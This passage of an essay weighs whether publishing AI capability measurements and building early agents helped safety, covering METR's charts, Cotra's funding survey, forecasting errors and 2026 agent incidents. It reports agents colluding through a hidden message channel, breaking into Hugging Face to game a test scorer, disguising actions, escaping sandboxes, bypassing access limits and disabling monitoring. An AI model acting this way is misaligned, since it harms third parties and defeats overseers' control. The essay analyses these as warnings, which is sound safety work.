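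If "tens of percent" means a 20% reduction in risk, and that benefit is five to ten times the harm from acceleration, then acceleration adds back roughly 2% to 4% of the risk. These figures are guesses, since nobody has measured any of the quantities, and the 20% describes a broad improvement in understanding to which any single publication would contribute only a little.

Christiano's reasons are easier to assess than his numbers. How well a laboratory protects a model from theft depends on how much harm it thinks a thief could do with it. A careful developer can still fail by assuming that its model can't tell a test from real use, and that assumption now looks wrong. Christiano thought such mistakes would matter most in the few years after he wrote, when the main danger would be that AI took humanity by surprise.

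He expected the information to affect outsiders more than the people building AI. Someone who works with language models every day already has a sense of what they can do, while an official or a journalist may not. He also thought recent progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, and little from detailed knowledge of what existing models could and couldn't do.

Christiano had helped set up ARC Evals, so he wasn't a neutral observer. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious that all his considerations favored the same conclusion, and said he had supported the team because he already believed measurement was valuable.

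### When a test becomes a target

One reader worried that laboratories would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests to show that they had the most capable model. The reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. A member of the ARC Evals team answered that the team had published how many agents completed each task, which made models similarly hard to compare.

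METR has since dropped that precaution and now publishes a time horizon for each model by name. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost screenshots of the chart of these results, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. One Google DeepMind engineer described the chart as many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

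It is harder to say whether the chart has changed what companies train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories had deliberately targeted these fields, where software can check the answers, and most of METR's tasks are of this kind. But customers pay for programming, which gives companies a better reason to work on it than a place on a chart. METR keeps tasks private, which makes it harder to train on them directly, but companies can still train on similar ones.

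Targeting a benchmark makes its published score less informative about other abilities. METR's November update tried to correct for this with more open-ended work, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The survey on agent benchmarks

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had run the contest Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini entered, planned to pay researchers to measure what language models and agents can do in the real world. Its staff thought almost no existing benchmarks were designed to track progress towards the most dangerous abilities. Ajeya Cotra, who led the plan, believed the work would bring superhuman AI closer but that the benefits outweighed this.

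Cotra wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse". If many people could each take some risky step, and one of them misjudges it as safe, that person's mistake is enough for it to happen. So she asked others in the field whether they would stop the project, and described the answers in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023). (An RFP, or request for proposals, invites researchers to apply for funding.)

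She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. They included academics, policy specialists, and staff of AI companies and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism. Each got a page on the benefits and risks and about four pages on the kinds of project she might fund. She told them in the email that she expected the work to shorten timelines.

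Thirty people answered, or 64%. When Cotra asked for their instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. She then asked whether the project would be good or bad overall, leaving aside what else the time and money could do:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Neither Nate Soares of MIRI nor Habryka voted against, though people sometimes cite them as dissenters. Soares answered "No idea". He thought tests could give a false sense of security, and that even good ones might leave people with nothing to do about the results. He wrote, "I don't think we have any workable plan" for reacting to dangerous capabilities. He expected developers either to train against the tools that revealed the danger or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down sharply. He would have preferred work on hard limits, where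 tests could help to set them and check that companies kept to them.

Habryka leaned toward supporting work on agents, with a condition that follows from his disagreement with Christiano over how people would build them. Spending $5 million to train leading models in many game environments seemed bad to him, but smaller fine-tuning projects, under about $1 million, seemed probably good. He was also more confident than most that slowing AI down is good, and he wasn't convinced that humanity today is especially well placed to handle the transition.

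A commenter thought an independent party should have run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the 47 people herself, knew who gave which answer, and opened her email by saying that she wanted to launch the project. Christiano was among the respondents, and Cotra disclosed that she was married to him, which made ARC Evals ineligible for the money.

These are real weaknesses, since people who hope for grants may hesitate to tell a funder that its idea is harmful. But even if the 17 people who did not reply had all opposed the project, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have favoured it.

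The result supports paying for measurement but provides little evidence about advancing agents. Open Philanthropy ruled out projects to build more capable agents. Its staff acknowledged in a webinar for applicants that the two can't be fully separated, because a fair test of what a model can do requires a reasonably good agent around it, but they expected most of the effort to go into measuring.

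### What became of the findings

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports that companies and others have used several benchmarks from the 2023 call to test leading models before release, but it judges that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. METR has the same problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even its enlarged set of tasks was already nearly too easy weeks after the set came out.

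Officials have at least received the findings. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart is a key reference in the International AI Safety Report, which synthesizes AI research for governments. On September 30, 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

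Neither a citation nor a hearing is a decision. The hearing was also about attacks by AI agents, a kind of event for which Christiano had made an exception. He expected capability measurements to be a main driver of policy unless there were major warning shots, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. Agents were breaking into companies during 2026, so it is difficult to tell how much attention the measurements would have received on their own.

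The year's incidents also show how much outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal. OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. Yudkowsky, Soares (as So8res) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complain that OpenAI gave only a partial account of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The public learned how serious the break-in was when METR published its investigation in August. AISI, by contrast, published a report on the agents that misbehaved in its own tests.

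Even the results of planned testing reach the public late and with the company's agreement. METR (2026) wrote down its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, including its view that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The observations were published on November 9, almost seven weeks later. Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

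The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further, proposing that the United States and China regulate advanced AI together and let each other see all their AI research, including training code. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that if either side dislikes what the other is doing, they discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. This is one possible answer to Soares's complaint that nobody has a plan for bad news. But it depends completely on the agreement, because sharing training code among competitors with no power to stop one another would mostly help everyone go faster.

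### How wrong the forecasts were

Christiano's case for publishing assumes that people underestimate AI. Todd checked that assumption against eighteen months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The largest errors came from superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and from the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

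| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

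Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

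Forecasters made these mistakes even though METR's chart was public, so publishing it didn't correct them quickly. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that forecasts halfway between the old and new trends turned out too low. More data fixed this, and Todd's forecasts improved by the end of that year.

The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to eighteen months. This is some of the best evidence for Christiano's view of who learns from published measurements. The people driving progress already expected a lot, so they would learn little from an accurate chart that would make them hurry, while officials and the public could learn a great deal. This reasoning may not hold for investors, because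 some of them may also have underestimated AI, and they can fund more of it once they realize that.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, is the best-known fast forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own forecast and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised that figure to about 75%. They calculated that at the original 65%, the scenario's move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

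## Whether early agents make autonomy normal

Experience with agents could also make people more or less careful with AI. If agents fail visibly while they are weak, the harm is small and people have time to change how they build and use them. Carlsmith hoped that smaller accidents would serve as warnings in this way. But weak agents mostly do no harm, so people may get used to letting AI act alone. By the time agents are strong enough to be dangerous, companies may depend on them too much to stop using them.

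Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, point out one way the habit can form. People are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. Suppose an agent asks a user for approval fifty times a day, and one request in a thousand is dangerous. The user will meet a dangerous request about every twenty days, and somebody who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

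Growing use of agents doesn't show which effect is stronger, because people should hand over more work as agents become more reliable. If people are learning from accidents, they should accept drawbacks such as slower releases or less freedom for agents, even in organisations that had no accident. If they are just getting used to autonomy, they will check agents less even where the agents are no more trustworthy, and change little after something goes wrong.

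### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents of 2023 gave little useful warning. Auto-GPT got stuck and ChaosGPT made no progress, which suggested that agents were clumsy, not that they would break rules to finish a task. The serious warnings came three years later, from much stronger agents.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the largest incident. Two of them work at METR, the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining its records. In July OpenAI was running security tests on tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They were mainly looking for information about the test's automatic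 scorer that would help them fool it, which makes this an extreme case of reward hacking.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. In about 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, tightening its limits on internet access and adding monitoring.

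In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He wants a judge to declare its practices a public nuisance, order it to change them, and take away any profits they produced (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The penalties are $2,500 for each proven violation, so a court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The summer's other disclosures support that reply, but a company would also say this if such failures were becoming normal.

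### AISI's own incident

AISI's accident is smaller but more informative about habits. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The worst was the attack on a software project that Christiano described in Toronto, which failed because a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

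AISI had itself given these agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as evaluators commonly did, to measure the most the models could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that had not seemed necessary. Working with harmless agents had accustomed AISI, which exists to find these dangers, to practices that were no longer safe.

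OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. AISI's agents misbehaved between July 25 and July 28, in tests that still had open internet access and no monitoring designed to stop them. AISI had little time to redesign the test, and its agents, unlike OpenAI's, had permission to be online. Still, after a public warning about one of the same models, GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI had not yet changed how it ran this test.

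Within an hour of the first alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Tests used to have internet access by default, but evaluators now have to justify it. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it planned an independent review with METR. In October it published an update on the security changes and the remaining work, followed by an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

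### Anthropic's reviews

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, in which it found three incidents where Claude had reached the open internet from inside a test (Fortune, 2026). This is the best example of one organisation learning from another's failure, and it took just over a week. It also shows how easily such failures go unnoticed, since Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure.

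Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when the classifier detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape a test, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

In September Anthropic reported an experiment on one of the three incidents. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic stressed that the models had only been trying to solve their exercises, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never hidden evidence. It thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

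A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases from both tests and the company's internal use of Claude. Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around data access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the summer's. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

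AI companies have also made commitments to the White House. They signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, and Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It is hard to tell how much the incidents influenced these commitments.

### What the investigations left out

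A warning is useful only if people find out what caused the failure. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks an independent investigation should establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents colluded or deceived anyone. It should then look for the cause, including whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned fix would remove that cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

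The public learned a good deal from the Hugging Face investigation about what the agents did, but much less about why training produced agents that would do it. Earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators noted that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Better isolation can prevent a repeat without anyone knowing the cause, but only where someone has thought to isolate the agents.

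Many failures may also never become public. According to the California complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, outsiders could not learn from about two-thirds of them. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI also said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

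### How much users hand over

Most people encounter agents through coding and office work rather than break-ins. Anthropic has studied how users' behaviour in Claude Code changes over time. Users can approve each action or turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent go ahead without asking. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and more than 40% of the time by 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as a "steady accumulation of trust."

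The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew as well. jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the same study, reports Anthropic's figures for the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic calls the gap between what models can handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". This resembles Christiano's overhang, except that the capability goes unused because people are still cautious about giving models autonomy.

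The same study contains evidence against complacency. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, especially when something seems unusual. The rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. These users may have stopped inspecting every step and started watching the work as a whole, roughly as a sensible manager does with a new employee. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so some of them may have been readier to trust it from the start.

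Asking users to approve every step is a weak safeguard. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Resilient Cyber. Most requests are presumably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a controlled study described by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

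Anthropic also measured auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead. It would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, compared with about 86% for human review. A user who switches from approving each action to auto mode therefore gives the agent more autonomy and gets a better check on it. Anthropic sells the product, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but the result is still a reason not to treat every increase in autonomy as a loss of safety.

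People also intervene less than one might expect when an agent does more. Yang's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* compares an agent called Computer with a search product. The agent paused to ask the user something, usually for approval, in 38% of sessions, against 0.8% for search. Yet users were no more likely to stop the agent than the search product. The frequent pauses may explain this, because a user who has already answered the agent's questions has less reason to interrupt. But when a person gets a say then depends largely on the software.

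Agents have meanwhile become part of ordinary work. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. After a warning, many people would find it hard to give up a tool they use for half the working week.

### Whether anything slowed down

Anthropic's report draws on about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, so it cannot show whether users became more cautious after July. The evidence about the companies is better. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took measures such as pausing some training and releases, slowing others, or releasing models to selected partners first. Teams that Anthropic had reassigned had to meet security criteria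 before returning to their usual work. "But neither is stopping," Axios adds. The companies prefer to call these measures "pacing", and leading developers signed a joint letter about it.

The pauses were real and presumably expensive, so they count as learning, but they were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, about two months after the break-in, even though Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. A company that had taken the summer's incidents as a warning about agents in general would have had a good reason to wait until it could monitor its new model's reasoning at least as well as the old one's.

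So far, there is more evidence of habituation than of caution. The organisations involved quickly learned how to run dangerous tests more safely, and some of them learned from one another. Their lasting changes mostly concern sandboxes, internet access and monitoring during evaluations, which customers never see. There is little sign that the incidents reduced what companies sell or what customers delegate. This could change, since the lawsuit is undecided and the outside auditors have barely started. The harm may also have been too small to justify a stronger response, because the agents accessed a few datasets and nobody was hurt. But the case for early warnings depends on people reacting to small harms, so if they react only to large ones, early agents give much less protection than the argument assumes.

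The order of events also weakens the case. Its supporters wanted people to make mistakes with weak agents and apply the lessons later. Instead, people had years of mostly harmless experience with weak agents, and the informative failures came after agents had become a large part of many people's jobs. Those who improved scaffolding in 2023 are not to blame for much of this, since the agents that people now rely on owe most of their ability to training. But they can't claim that the early agents provided a timely warning.

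### The case against building agents

Anyone who finds this worrying might conclude that people should build something else. Mitchell and colleagues object to one kind of agent in particular. They sort systems by how much the model controls:

| Kind of system | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
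| Tool call | Which tool to run and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

At levels of autonomy up to the multi-step agent, developers decide which tools a system can use, so they can rule out whole kinds of harm in advance, for example by blocking messages to outsiders. But a system that writes and runs its own code can do things its developers never thought of. An error early in a long task can also spread to later steps, and actions that are safe one at a time can be harmful together. If an outsider hijacks the agent, it can leak private information that helps the attacker find the next victim. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

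Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. If a computer had had the authority to respond, nobody could have corrected the error.

The paper by Mitchell and colleagues has aged well in one respect. All four worked at Hugging Face, and seventeen months later, agents that could write and run their own code went beyond their limits and broke into the company's systems. But the limit the paper sets on autonomy is now hard to maintain. Voyager was already writing and running its own programs in Minecraft in 2023, and coding agents do so all day. The paper defines full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a sandbox might still be acceptable.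 Safety then depends on the sandbox, which is what failed at OpenAI.

The case for semi-autonomy also depends on what kind of control people keep. The officers in 1980 had a strong reason to check a single frightening alarm. Someone approving the fortieth command of the afternoon has less reason to look closely, and the study with paid testers shows how little such approval can catch. Limits that developers build into the system, such as a fixed list of tools, don't depend on anyone's attention. Semi-autonomy is therefore a better safeguard when it relies on built-in limits than when it relies on asking the user.

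### A scientist that does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, arguing that nobody knows how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour, and that the result could be an irreversible loss of human control. Because the likelihood is unknown but the harm would be extreme, they apply the precautionary principle, which calls for evaluating such risks carefully before taking them. They want developers to concentrate on what they call Scientist AI, which explains the world without acting in it.

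The proposed system, Scientist AI, combines a world model that generates theories to explain the available data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. Bengio and colleagues worry that a pure text predictor, which Brandes favoured in 2023, may pick up self-preservation and deceit from the people it imitates. Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as something to explain. Given a lie, it should learn why someone would tell it, without developing a tendency to lie itself.

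They expect this design to get safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with current systems, which in some experiments become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

The usual reply is that goal-directed behaviour may emerge in a system meant only to answer questions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raised this worry, and Bengio and colleagues try to design against it. Suppose a system predicts elections, and people believe it. Its predictions can influence the vote, so training that rewards accurate predictions may favour self-fulfilling ones. The system would then be steering events though nobody asked it to. Bengio and colleagues would keep the training objective independent of the system's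 effects on the real world. They would also ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, and have a second copy of it withhold answers that would affect the world in unethical ways.

It is unclear whether these measures would work at very high levels of ability. But the worry that a question-answering system might unexpectedly develop goals is a weak reason to prefer agents, because the system would then be something like an agent, and agents have goals from the beginning.

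A more practical objection is that other people can turn a good question-answering system into an agent, as Auto-GPT did with GPT-4. Someone could do the same to Scientist AI, and the better its answers, the more capable the resulting agent would be. This is Christiano's overhang again, because a world with excellent question-answering systems and no experience of agents might need only a short script to build very strong ones. Keeping the system away from people who would write that script requires the kind of access control that Yum doubted would last.

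Bengio and colleagues accept that society may build agents anyway, so they also propose Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and compare it with a limit that people have set:

block the action if P(harm, given the action and the situation) > limit

Companies are more likely to adopt this part of the proposal because it lets them keep selling agents. Claude Code's auto mode is already a cruder version of such a guardrail, but it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, even though each was a single command shown plainly in the testers' prompts. A guardrail for stronger agents would also have to recognise harm that comes from many steps that each look harmless.
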